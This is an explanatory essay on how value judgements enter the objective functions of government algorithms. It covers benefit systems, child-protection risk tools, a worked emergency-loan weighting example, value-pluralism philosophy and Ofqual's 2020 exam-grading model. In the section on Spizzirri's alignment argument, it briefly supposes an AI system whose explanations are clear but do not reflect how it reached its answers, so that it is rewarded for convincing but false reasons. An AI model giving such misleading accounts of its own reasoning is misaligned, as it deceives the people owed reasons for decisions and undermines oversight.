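# Value judgement and quantified objectives in algorithmic public administration

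## What does it mean to give a public agency's algorithm an objective?

Algorithmic public administration is the use of computer systems by government bodies for work that officials used to do by hand, such as checking benefit claims, choosing which cases to inspect, reading letters from the public and drafting documents. Some of these systems only carry out instructions. Others search for the best of many possible answers, which requires a measure of what counts as best. Engineers call this measure an objective function, and the algorithm makes it as large or as small as it can. A parcel company can use miles driven as its objective and be roughly right. Choosing an objective is harder for a public agency because statutes and ministers set it several goals at once and seldom specify how much of one is worth giving up for another.

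The economist Maximilian Kasy (2019) argues in *No Data in the Void* that value judgements enter any data-based decision through the objective function. When a government considers raising the minimum wage, data on past rises can help predict the effect on employment if the new rise resembles the old ones, but they cannot determine how many lost jobs would be too many. Kasy also describes employment agencies that use software to match unemployed people to vacancies and try to maximise the share of matches that lead to a job. If an agency penalises people who turn down offers, the software might steer skilled workers into jobs well below their training, and each placement would still count as a success. Kasy presents this plausible outcome as a risk rather than a finding.

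Scholars of government use the phrase "public values" for the ends and standards that people expect government to serve, such as legality, equality, efficiency and care for the individual case. There is no agreed list of these values. De Graaf and van der Wal (2017), in *Without Blinders*, read 50 publications on the subject from political science, economics and law, and found that each discipline used the term in its own way, with little sign that the authors had read one another. Bozeman (2019), in *Public values*, surveyed more than 2,000 people in the United States, who agreed widely on a handful of values but answered inconsistently when asked to apply them to particular decisions.

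### Three kinds of system

The oldest kind of agency algorithm is the hand-written rule. Someone turns criteria from a statute or policy into code, such as "if the claimant has a child under 18, pay this amount". *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that computers made 77% of child benefit decisions in the Netherlands in 2014, and that they settle about 90% of the country's 11 million annual tax returns. These are automated decisions in the strict sense, because no official takes a meaningful part in deciding about the person. Although nothing is being optimised, people still make value choices when they set the conditions and decide what the form has room to record. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes a system for deciding who should get a state-provided caregiver. It had a field for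 foot problems, and an assessor recorded that an amputee had none.

In a learned predictor, software derives the rule from past records instead of a person writing it. The software finds the combination of recorded facts that best forecasts some result and uses that combination to score each new case. The agency then acts on cases that score above a cut-off. Sometimes the result is a human judgement, as when designers train essay-marking software on the marks teachers gave to earlier essays. The designers treat those marks as the correct answers, or "ground truth". In other systems the result is an event, such as an arrest or an unpaid loan.

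Building a predictor involves value choices at several points, beginning with the choice of what to predict. The Silicon Valley Triage Tool, in Santa Clara County, California, uses data from seven county agencies to predict which homeless people will cost public services most over the next year, so that the county can house them first. *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Levy, Chasalow and Riley, 2021) allows that this may well be defensible, since the people who cost most may also have high needs, and the savings may pay for help to others. Ranking people by cost could also give lower priority to young people, who cost little now but may cost and suffer more over the long run. The tool's creators called it fair and objective, but it can be objective only in how it predicts cost, and the choice to predict cost was a value judgement.

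Often an agency cannot measure what it cares about and has to use a measurable proxy. Allegheny County's Family Screening Tool is meant to forecast child abuse and neglect. Because maltreatment is hard to observe, the tool's designers had it predict whether someone would report the child to the county again and whether the child would go into foster care. Reports fall disproportionately on Black and biracial families, and foster placement depends partly on the agency's own actions. The tool therefore forecasts the conduct of the county and the people who make reports at least as much as the conduct of parents.

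A weight is a number that sets how much one aim counts against another when designers add them together. In ordinary policymaking, a committee argues about which criteria matter and how much each should count. A learned predictor instead weights each criterion by how well it forecasts the target in the data, so the choice of target has to reflect all of the agency's aims. Designers can build a composite target, for example by giving set shares to academic promise and need, but Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note that this soon becomes unwieldy and rarely gets much debate. Designers can also impose a constraint, a condition that every acceptable answer must meet whatever its score. For example, they might forecast reoffending as accurately as possible, provided that equal proportions of each group get bail. Somebody must also set the threshold, the score at which the agency acts. In child protection,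 a low threshold sends caseworkers to more families who have done nothing wrong, while a high one misses more children in danger. Better accuracy reduces both errors, but the agency must still decide how many needless visits are acceptable to avoid missing one child in danger.

The newest kind of system is the language model, which is trained on text and takes instructions and answers in ordinary language. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four uses in policymaking: collecting material such as citizens' views, interpreting it, drawing it together and drafting text. Language models appeal partly because they can work with prose. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work in Canada, points to the context in caseworkers' notes, much of which a risk score would leave out.

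Value choices are harder to find when an official asks a language model for a summary, because the official names no target and sets no cut-off. The choices are in the wording of the request, the developer's training of the model, and the tests the agency used to judge it good enough. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) rates more than 30 models for Dutch government use on quality, bias and efficiency, and describes the question of which models fit governmental values in local languages as still largely open. An agency that uses these ratings to choose a model must still weigh quality against bias.

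### Who exercises discretion

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation No. R (80) 2* (1980) defines a discretionary power as one that lets an authority choose, among several lawful decisions, the one it finds most appropriate. Officials using such a power must keep to its purpose and avoid unfair discrimination. They must also apply general guidelines consistently while taking account of the circumstances of each case, two duties that are in tension.

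Staff who deal directly with the public make many of an agency's choices. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* uses that term for schools, police and welfare departments, lower courts and other agencies whose staff meet the public and have wide discretion over benefits and sanctions. Lipsky held that their daily decisions and routines in effect become the policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces how computers changed such work in the Netherlands. Officials who awarded student grants once knew their applicants and judged them. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. By the early 1980s the officials did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposal, and after a very detailed new statute in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer did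 the rest. The system's designers now made the choices, since they had to decide what vague terms meant and write those meanings into code that applied to every student. An administrative court rejected one of these choices, their version of the rules on travel expenses.

Whether it is bad for officials to lose discretion depends on how they used it. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024) recounts an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that automation promotes freedom and equality, because people no longer depend on the arbitrary will of whoever handles their file. The decisions of Dutch grants officers are good evidence for this, since they gave women smaller grants on the ground that women could sew their own clothes. But automation can also stop officials from making exceptions when a rule misfires. A Dutch prosecutor could reduce a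 speeding fine if the driver proved that a traffic sign had been missing, until the automated scheme made that impossible. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues more generally that a rule in code can be relaxed only by redesigning the system. Some front-line judgement remains, however. Zouridis and colleagues cite research by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that officials in computerised agencies were still interpreting and making choices, although the technology hid this.

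Bovens and Zouridis observe that a law in if/then form translates readily into a decision tree, while a law that only lists the interests an official must weigh does not. Ben Green treats the second situation as normal in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), describing public policies as full of ambiguous and conflicting goals that officials use their discretion to settle in light of each case. To automate that kind of decision, an agency has to specify in advance how to weigh the interests involved.

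### One loan, three firms

Suppose a government has money for one more emergency loan to a struggling business. Diane Coyle, professor of public policy at Cambridge, asks in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* whether such help should go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. She notes that an automated scheme must be told whether to save jobs, maximise repayment, or perhaps weight the two equally. Even equal weighting takes a side, as the invented numbers below show. Each score is the simple average of a firm's figures for jobs and repayment, after one of two common methods has put them on the same scale.

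| Firm | Jobs | Chance of repaying | Score if each column is divided by its largest value | Score if each column is rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.50 | **0.78** | 0.50 |
| B | 40 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| C | 72 | 0.72 | 0.76 | **0.54** |

A system that maximises jobs selects A, and one that maximises repayment selects B. With equal weights, the first method selects A and the second selects C.

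The methods disagree because each sets a different exchange rate between jobs and repayment. Dividing by the largest value makes 100 jobs worth 90 percentage points of repayment, or about 1.1 jobs a point. Rescaling from 0 to 1 uses the gap between best and worst instead, which makes 60 jobs worth 40 points, or 1.5 jobs a point. Firm A has 28 more jobs than C, but C is 22 points safer, so C ranks above A only if a point is worth more than 28/22, or about 1.27, jobs. A therefore ranks above C under the first method and below it under the second. Above about 1.78 jobs a point, B overtakes C as well.

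Rescaling also allows a firm that could not win the loan to change who does. Suppose a fourth firm applies, with 10 jobs and a 0.50 chance of repaying. The gap between the most and fewest jobs grows from 60 to 90, which raises the value of a point to 2.25 jobs, and the loan now goes to B.

Adding a constraint does not avoid the problem, because somebody still has to choose the threshold. If the government refused any firm with less than a 0.70 chance of repaying and then maximised jobs, it would select C; at 0.75 it would select B. The difficulty is not limited to made-up cases. Levy and colleagues cite work by Rediet Abebe and others on subsidies for households that a sudden loss of income might ruin, where slightly different and equally plausible definitions of the aim can completely reverse the order in which households should get help.

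### The argument

The case against treating public purposes as something to optimise is short.

1. To optimise, a system needs a complete ranking of the outcomes open to it: for any two, either one stands above the other or they tie.
2. Public purposes are plural, and politics often leaves them unranked.
3. So when an agency optimises in pursuit of such purposes, someone must supply a ranking that politics did not.

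The first premise is true almost by definition, because an objective function gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The agency can avoid weighing jobs against repayment only when one firm is better on both, as firm A would be against a firm with 90 jobs and a 0.45 chance of repaying. This never happens among A, B and C, because ranking them by jobs gives the exact reverse of ranking them by repayment. Hand-written rules partly avoid the problem, since a rule needs only a verdict for each case, and people can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about its purpose.

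The second premise is a factual claim that is truer in some settings than in others. A bank and its customers both want to stop fraud, so a fraud detector raises few worries about conflicting aims. In other settings, Coyle writes for Brookings, the aims of a policy often go unstated because the policy began as a compromise between people with different goals. Value pluralists, who hold that several basic values cannot be reduced to one, would expect conflict to persist even among people of goodwill. The premise holds if nobody with the authority to rank the values has done so. It does not require incommensurability, the stronger thesis that some values have no common measure.

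It matters who makes the value judgement in an algorithm's objective. It may be a contractor. Procurement is often exempt from the procedures that American agencies must follow when they make policy, and Levy and colleagues relay a warning from Mulligan and Bamberger that substantive policy choices can pass to outside developers in this way. It may also be an analyst who rescaled two columns without knowing that this was a policy choice. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) calls the result "values laundering", in which apparent technical neutrality hides a normative choice. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a dissertation on public space, adds that a single score can erase structured disagreement and turn a political conflict into a question of measurement.

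The supplied ranking is not necessarily worse than what came before. Politicians had not given the Dutch grants officers a ranking, so the officers made their own for each applicant, and nobody could inspect them. An objective function at least applies the same ranking to everyone, and critics can challenge it if the agency publishes it. However, a bad ranking then affects every case.

The argument applies most directly to policy trade-offs like the loan. It applies less clearly to legal interpretation, because a statute may have a right reading that a machine could get closer to, in which case the ranking would come from the law itself. Consultation analysis, the work of sorting what members of the public say about a proposal, involves more than counting, because two careful readers can put the same letter under different headings.

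Reformers have proposed three remedies. The first is to settle the trade-offs through open deliberation before anyone writes the code, which would give the missing ranking of aims a legitimate source. The second is to leave the system as it is but let an official override it when its answer looks wrong for the person concerned. The third is to restrict by law what agencies may automate, so that some decisions stay with people who can weigh the aims case by case.

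## Can competing public values be put on one scale?

People deliberating about a policy's trade-offs can rank its aims only if such aims can be ranked at all. Value monists think that in principle they can. They believe there is one basic value, and that everything else worth having is a form of it or a means to it. For Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, that value was pleasure, so liberty and health mattered for the pleasure they bring. Value pluralists deny that there is one basic value, and theirs is now the more common view among philosophers. Blum observed in 2023 that only a few contemporary authors defend monism.

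Isaiah Berlin, the best-known pluralist, held that liberty and equality conflict however well people run a society. Gjalt de Graaf's *Value-Based Governance* (2025) quotes his remark that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs". Values can conflict in this way and still be comparable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, distinguishes this kind of conflict from two stronger claims. Values are incommensurable if they lack a common unit, such as the metre for length. Options are incomparable if not even a rough comparison between them holds. Someone can be certain that a child's life matters more than a beach holiday without believing that the life is worth some number of holidays.

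The philosopher Bernard Williams similarly held that we can weigh two considerations without appealing to a third that they have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) quotes him calling the common assumption that we need one "at once very powerful and utterly baseless". For example, a planning authority that refuses a profitable tower because it would spoil the view of a cathedral can weigh beauty against money without putting a price on the view.

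Incommensurability is still a problem for cost-benefit analysis, which states every effect of a policy in money. Chang argues that if some values have no common unit with money, the method cannot accurately measure the lives saved by a workplace safety rule against its equipment costs. Chang also reports that Aristotle denied that money measures all value but thought an agreed currency might be adequate for practical purposes. On that view, an agency can use one scale without believing that it measures all value. The exchange rates between values are then conventions, and the public can ask who set them and why.

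### A small improvement

Incomparability is harder to establish, and the main argument for it begins with cases in which neither option seems better. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Ruth Chang later generalised the reasoning and named it the small-improvement argument. For example, a town council might be able to pay either to restore a theatre or to open a clinic.

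1. The theatre is neither better nor worse for the town than the clinic.
2. The theatre with one extra row of seats is better than the theatre without it.
3. The theatre with the extra row is still not better than the clinic.
4. So the theatre and the clinic are not equally good, because anything better than the theatre would then be better than the clinic too.

The theatre is therefore neither better nor worse than the clinic, nor equal to it. The argument is valid, so critics have to reject one of the judgements about the theatre and the clinic. Some think that one of the two is better but the councillors don't know enough to tell which. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, think that "better for the town" is vague, as "bald" is. It may be neither true nor false that the theatre is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. Broome also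 argued that vagueness rules out incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that many counterexamples have weakened a principle he relied on. The simpler case for vagueness still holds, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

These diagnoses have different consequences for anyone writing an objective function. If the councillors are merely ignorant, there is a correct exchange rate between theatres and clinics, and research could bring them closer to it. If the comparison is vague, any rate within a certain range is acceptable, and none is better than the others. If the small-improvement argument succeeds, no exchange rate accurately represents the comparison.

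Chang thinks the argument succeeds but the options remain comparable. In *The possibility of parity* (2002) she proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par", alongside better, worse and equal. Her best-known example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they are too different to be exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, until one is plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one small step in a single respect cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is also comparable with Michelangelo. Henrik Andersson objects in *Parity and Comparability* (2016) that this may beg the question, because anyone who believes in incomparability has reason to doubt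 the principle about small steps.

A single score cannot represent parity, whether or not parity exists. If a system gives the theatre and the clinic 50 points each, an extra row of seats that raises the theatre to 50.1 puts it ahead, although the councillors judged that the extra seats should not decide the choice. The agency could instead give each option a range, say 40 to 60, and treat options with overlapping ranges as unranked, but it would then have a shortlist rather than a winner.

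Amartya Sen's rule for choosing from such a list, which he calls maximisation, is that a choice is justified if no other option is better. This is a weaker demand than being at least as good as every other option. Raz similarly thought that reasons often make several options eligible and leave us to pick one by an act of will. That seems fine for choosing between a banana and a pear, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value pluralism objects that it looks arbitrary in moral choices. The objection is stronger in government, where the people who wanted the clinic can expect a reason. Free picking can also go wrong over time. A council could swap its theatre plan for a slightly poorer clinic, and then the clinic for a theatre poorer than the original, even though neither swap was for something worse than what it gave up. Broome's answer is that individuals should stand by an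 earlier choice unless they are ready to disown it. Public bodies do something similar when they follow precedent.

### What a single score requires

A score represents a ranking if better options always get higher numbers and tied options get the same number. Such a score can exist only if the ranking is complete, meaning that no pair is left unranked, and transitive, meaning that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. For a finite list of options, these two conditions are enough, because an official can give the worst option 0, the next 1, and so on.

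When options can vary by tiny amounts, a complete and transitive ranking may have no matching score. The usual extra condition is continuity, which means that if one option is better than another, a small enough change to either does not reverse the order. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in the 1950s that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of quantities always has a matching score.

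Strict priority breaks the continuity condition. Suppose a transport authority ranks plans by safety and uses savings only to break ties. If two plans are equally safe, the authority prefers one that saves £1 million to one that saves nothing. But if the plan without savings becomes safer by any amount, however small, the authority prefers that one instead.

No score can represent this ranking if safety varies continuously. At each level of safety, the plan that saves £1 million must score higher than the plan that saves nothing, which leaves a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of safety cannot overlap, because every plan at a higher level outscores every plan at a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so every level of safety would need a different fraction. This is impossible because, as Georg Cantor proved, a continuous scale has more points than there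 are fractions.

An agency that gives safety strict priority over savings can still combine them in one score if it measures safety in whole points and all savings are below £1 million. It multiplies the safety points by a million and adds the savings in pounds. It can also sort the plans by safety and then by savings, without using a score. The more serious drawback of strict priority is that plans almost never tie on safety when it is measured finely, so savings hardly ever affect the choice, which few authorities would knowingly accept.

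### The balanced option that no weights select

Most agencies that combine several aims use a weighted sum, which excludes some reasonable choices. Suppose a benefits office compares three ways of handling appeals, scoring each from 0 to 10 for speed and for care over the individual case.

- The fast procedure gets (10, 0).
- The thorough procedure gets (0, 10).
- The balanced procedure gets (4, 4).

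One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every aim and better on at least one. None of these procedures dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto frontier, the set of undominated options. Let *w* be the weight on speed, between 0 and 1, and let 1 − *w* be the weight on care. The fast procedure scores 10*w*, the thorough one scores 10(1 − *w*), and the balanced one always scores 4. The fast procedure scores at least 5 when *w* is at least a half, and the thorough one scores more than 5 otherwise, so the balanced procedure never has the highest score.

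The same thing could have happened with the emergency loan. Firm C, the compromise between jobs and repayment, had 72 jobs and a 0.72 chance of repaying, and it won at some exchange rates. With a 0.68 chance, it would still have been undominated but could not have won at any rate. It would have beaten firm A only if a percentage point of repayment were worth more than about 1.56 jobs, but it would have lost to firm B at any rate above about 1.45 jobs a point.

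Many people would choose the balanced appeals procedure because they find a system with no care or no speed intolerable. Their preference is not irrational, and some formulas reproduce it. If the office scores each procedure by its lower mark, the balanced one gets 4 and the other two get 0. If it multiplies the marks, the balanced one gets 16 and the others again get 0. But the two formulas can rank other procedures differently. A procedure marked (3, 9) scores below (4, 4) by its lower mark and above it by multiplication. Somebody has to choose the formula, and that choice cannot be derived from data on appeals.

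Chang describes values that behave like this as organic unities, in which the worth of the whole depends on the balance of its parts. The philosophers Brian Hedden and Daniel Muñoz reply that balance is one more respect in which options can be better or worse. If the office added a column for balance, a weighted sum could select the middle procedure, but the office would have to think of that column before the system ran.

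### When citizens disagree

The conflicts among values discussed so far can arise within one person. Disagreement among citizens is a separate problem, which remains even if each citizen can rank every option perfectly. Suppose three citizens rank a clinic, a theatre and a park.

| Citizen | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Clinic | Theatre | Park |
| Ben | Theatre | Park | Clinic |
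| Cal | Park | Clinic | Theatre |

Of three voters, Ann and Cal prefer the clinic to the theatre, Ann and Ben prefer the theatre to the park, and Ben and Cal prefer the park to the clinic. A majority therefore prefers the clinic to the theatre, the theatre to the park, and the park to the clinic. No score can represent these preferences, because the clinic would have to score higher than itself.

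The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that the fault is not peculiar to majority voting. When there are at least three options, no rule can turn citizens' rankings into one complete and transitive public ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings the citizens hold.
- If every citizen ranks one option above another, so does the public ranking.
- The public order of two options depends only on how citizens rank those two.
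- No single citizen's ranking always prevails.

There are several ways out, and each gives up an assumption. One is to assume that opinions vary less. If the options lie along a line, such as levels of spending, and each citizen has a favourite level and likes others less the further they are from it in either direction, majority voting cannot produce a cycle. Another is to let the order of two options depend on a third. Giving points for first, second and third places does this, and it always produces a complete ranking. But an option that nobody wants can then change the winner, as a hopeless fourth applicant changed who got the loan.

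An agency can also use more information than Arrow allowed, since his rules take in only each citizen's ranking of the options. If officials can compare how much each person gains or loses, they can add up the gains or give priority to the worst off, and both methods satisfy the rest of Arrow's conditions. Such comparisons again require a common scale, this time across people. The political philosopher John Rawls rejected adding up gains for that reason, arguing that one person's benefit does not compensate another for hardship. Finally, the agency can settle for a partial ranking, which is safe because it places one option above another only when every citizen agrees, but which seldom settles a contested question.

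### Do officials reveal their weights?

Some argue that officials already put competing values on one scale. Every working day, officials choose between jobs and repayment, or speed and care, and each choice gives up some of one for some of the other. On this view, the official must have an exchange rate in mind, even if nobody has written it down, and an algorithm with explicit weights only makes that rate visible.

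Officials can make the same choice for different reasons. One who gave the loan to firm C might have valued each percentage point in the chance of repayment at between 1.27 and 1.78 jobs. Another might have refused every firm with less than a 0.70 chance of repaying and then compared the rest by number of jobs. A third might have looked for the firm with no serious weakness. All three would have chosen C, but they could disagree about the next set of applicants. We can work out from their choice which exchange rates would have led to C, but not whether any of them used one.

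A mathematical objection supports the same conclusion. In *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective* (2020), Kloumann and Tygert observe that any behaviour maximises some function, namely the one that assigns 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else. Nobody can use that function to make a decision, because it can only be written down afterwards. Weights fitted to officials' past decisions are more informative if they also predict new choices, but they still only summarise what officials tend to do, so an agency that copies them into software also copies the officials' mistakes.

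De Graaf cites a study of crime, retirement and refugee policy by David Thacher and Martin Rein, which found that policymakers often do not treat conflicting values as measurable on one scale. They may favour one value for some years and then another, give responsibility for different values to different bodies, or reason from earlier cases. An agency that divides responsibility in this way may never set a rate for trading one value against another.

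Pluralists often attribute good decisions of this kind to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for a trained judgement that sees what to do without calculating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on pluralism warns that, without further explanation, this faculty looks like magical vision. In a government office, outsiders also cannot easily tell wisdom from prejudice. The Dutch officials who gave women smaller student grants were using their judgement too. The practical reply therefore keeps some force as advice, because an agency should treat like cases alike and published weights help it do so. This is a reason to adopt a common scale, but it does not show that officials already had one.

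### Constraints and frontiers

Designers who do not want to weigh a value against others in the objective can make it a constraint instead. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, call these limits values-driven constraints and report that designers often treat fairness this way. Kloumann and Tygert favour limits more generally. They suggest that builders of algorithms imitate the legal system, which prohibits certain acts and reacts to abuses without trying to find the best possible conduct for everyone.

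The approach suits rights well. A rule that nobody loses a benefit without a chance to reply is either kept or broken, and no saving makes up for breaking it. The approach works less well for things that come in degrees, because the choice of limit determines how much of one value is given up for another. In the loan example, the government would give up 32 jobs for 18 percentage points of repayment by raising the minimum chance of repayment from 0.70 to 0.75, though no one had stated that exchange. Moderate defenders of rights face a similar question when they let a right give way in an emergency, since someone has to decide how grave the emergency must be. Constraints can also clash, as some measures of fairness do, and then no option satisfies them all.

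Multi-objective methods instead keep the aims separate. They compute the Pareto frontier and show it to a person, who chooses from it. This removes options that nobody has reason to want, such as the fourth loan applicant, without weighing the aims against each other. It helps less as the number of aims grows. If 100 options have random and unrelated scores, on average about 5 are on the frontier when there are two aims and about 44 when there are five. Real aims often overlap, which shortens the list, but an agency with many purposes is still likely to face a long one.

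Austin Spizzirri objects in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that these methods only postpone the weighing, because a system must eventually act on one option from the frontier. It does so by a hidden weighting, by an arbitrary choice, or by asking a person every time, which does not scale. The objection holds for a system that decides thousands of claims a day. But a minister choosing one pension reform decides only once, and a clear picture of the frontier may be the most useful thing an analyst can provide.

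### Does pluralism matter to an administrator?

Scholars of public administration have disagreed about whether value pluralism has practical consequences. Hendrik Wagenaar and Michael Spicer both drew on Berlin to describe the work of officials, and Spicer used pluralism to defend a larger role for politics in administration. In 2014 Patrick Overeem and Jelle Verhoef criticized both, arguing that pluralism is a theory about the nature of values, that it implies no particular way of running an agency, and that Wagenaar and Spicer had drawn conclusions from it that did not match each other.

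Spicer (2014), in *In Defense of Value Pluralism in Public Administration*, maintained that value pluralism helps us understand the part politics should play in how people think about, teach and practise administration. Wagenaar argued in *The Necessity of Value Pluralism in Administrative Practice* that people in a world of conflict must exercise practical moral judgement. He narrowed his claim a year later in *Administrative Decision Making* (Wagenaar, 2015), saying that he had used pluralism to explain how officials faced with hard choices mostly reached decisions that people judged reasonable, and had not deduced a method from it. The critics Overeem and Verhoef (2015) also softened their position, concluding in *Value pluralism and the usefulness of philosophical theory for public administration* that such concepts can be of considerable use if scholars handle them carefully.

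De Graaf (2015) took the pluralists' side more firmly, arguing in *The bright future of value pluralism in public administration* that government has many conflicting values that matter in their own right, and that this is enough to speak of incommensurability. This does not follow, because a government might have a good exchange rate between conflicting values, such as jobs and repayment in the loan example. His later book offers the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a warning. Between 2013 and 2019 the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, after politicians had put fraud prevention above every other value. The case shows what can happen when an agency ignores most of its values, but it does not count against monism, because a monist who gave reasonable weight to the families' suffering would condemn the policy just as strongly.

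*The Rationalities of Public Values* (Rutgers, 2019) gives the fullest statement of the sceptical view. Rutgers points out that researchers cannot tell by observation whether two values are incommensurable or just very hard to reconcile. Officials have to act either way. They can appeal to a further value such as fairness, toss a coin, or follow a procedure that people accept as legitimate, and each of these works equally well whether or not the values are incommensurable.

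Rutgers is persuasive about officials, who can put off a hard comparison until a case requires it. A system designer has to make the comparison before the first case arrives, because the objective function must contain it. Overeem and Verhoef are right that pluralism yields no method, since it does not tell the designer which weights to use. But if the values have no common measure, as pluralists hold, the agency can defend its weights as lawful, consistent or widely accepted, but not as an accurate measurement of what the values are worth.

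### Can any fixed specification be enough?

Spizzirri makes a much stronger claim about AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. He argues that no fixed statement of those values can be enough for systems that grow more capable and act more independently. He gives three reasons: facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, human values are plural and have no common measure, and a widely used system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification.

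Spizzirri illustrates the last point with transparency. Designers might define it as giving clear explanations, then find that their system's explanations are clear but do not reflect how it reached its answers. This matters for public agencies that owe people reasons for decisions, since a definition that once seemed adequate could come to reward convincing but false reasons. He adds that the usual repairs undermine one another. For example, designers can keep several objectives to respect pluralism, but each one's meaning may shift once people use the system.

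Spizzirri acknowledges some of the weak points in his case. He accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and many agency systems, such as benefit calculators, fit that description. He also says he has proved only that the known repairs fail, not that every fixed specification must. His use of Berlin has a less obvious problem. He argues that because values have no common measure, there is no complete ranking of outcomes, and so no objective function can represent them. Under Chang's distinction, the first step does not follow, because people can rank things that have no common unit. His conclusion requires incomparability or parity, and Berlin's examples of conflict do not establish either.

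Spizzirri also considers regular updating an inadequate remedy, because the system still works towards a fixed target between updates. Statutes are fixed between amendments too, but governments manage with them because courts, appeals and later legislatures can correct the results. He could answer that judges adapt a statute to new circumstances in each case, while a deployed objective function stays the same until someone rewrites it. If so, his complaint is about how quickly a specification can be corrected and who can correct it, and an agency can influence both.

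## What happens when a policy compromise is turned into a target?

People who think prison should punish offenders and people who think it should reform them can accept the same sentencing guidelines, as Diane Coyle observes for Brookings. An agreement like this can break down when an agency automates it, because the designers must decide which purpose comes first.

### England's exam grades in 2020

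Students in England normally take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18, and universities make many of their offers conditional on A-level grades. The grades reward the work each student does in the exam, let universities compare this year's applicants with last year's, and hold every school to the same standard. In an ordinary year nobody has to rank these purposes, because one set of exams serves them all.

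On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled the summer exams because of the pandemic. Five days later the education secretary told Parliament that students would receive calculated grades instead, distributed much as in other years. The exam regulator, Ofqual, had to find a method, which its *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes in detail.

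For each subject, teachers sent in the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and a ranking of the students. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggests that people are better at comparing students than at predicting their results. The predicted grades were generous, and would have raised the share of A levels at the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from about 51% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a student would do on a good day.

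Some schools were more generous than others, so Ofqual built a model to bring them to one standard. Except in small classes, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their rankings. It had four main steps:

1. Take the spread of grades that the school's students had achieved in the subject in recent years.
2. Adjust it if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than those past students had.
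3. Give out the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
4. Move borderline students up or down so that the national results in the subject match a statistical prediction.

In the second step, Ofqual applied the formula *P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*) to each grade in turn. Here *c* is the share of the school's past students who reached that grade or better, *q* is the share expected from national patterns given the earlier exam results of this year's students, and *p* is the equivalent expected share for past students. To set *r*, Ofqual calculated the share of students whose earlier results it could find, both for the current year and for the past years, and used the lower figure. A school with patchy records therefore got a smaller adjustment.

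Ofqual illustrates this with a school that had 35 students taking a subject. In the previous three years, 42.7% of its students had earned at least a B. This year's students had somewhat better earlier results, so *q* (43.7%) was higher than *p* (38.3%), and *r* was 0.89. The predicted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5%, so the students ranked 1 to 17 got a B or better. Four of the school's 89 past students had failed, and the model provisionally failed the student ranked 35th, whatever grade the teacher had predicted.

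A student's own work in the subject affected the result only through the ranking. A brilliant student at a school with no recent A* grades could rank first and still miss an A*, because the top-ranked student received only the best grade in the school's predicted distribution. Coyle likewise criticises the model for penalising the best pupils at schools with poor past results.

Past results are a poor guide to how a class of four will perform, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades where numbers were small. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in the past data. This kind of average stays low if either number is low. Ofqual used only the teachers' grades if the figure was below 5, only the model if it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between. A school with 5 students this year and 15 in the past data had a harmonic mean of 7.5, so the teachers'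 grades received 75% of the weight.

Ofqual expected this rule to favour small classes, since teachers tend to be generous. It could have kept the national results steady by marking larger classes down further, but it judged that unfair to the students in them and accepted some inflation instead. The limits of 5 and 15 were also a compromise. Higher limits would have protected more students from unreliable statistics, but inflated grades further and left fewer students under the same rule. Ofqual chose the middle of three pairs of limits it had simulated. Assuming generous teachers, the three pairs raised the share of A levels at A or above by 0.43, 0.89 and 1.51 percentage points.

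The effects differed by subject and type of school. In Latin, where 72% of schools had small classes, the share of students with an A or above was 19.7 points higher than the statistical prediction. In psychology, where 8% of schools had small classes, it was 0.5 points higher. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose from 2019 by 4.7 points at fee-paying schools, 2.0 points at comprehensive schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

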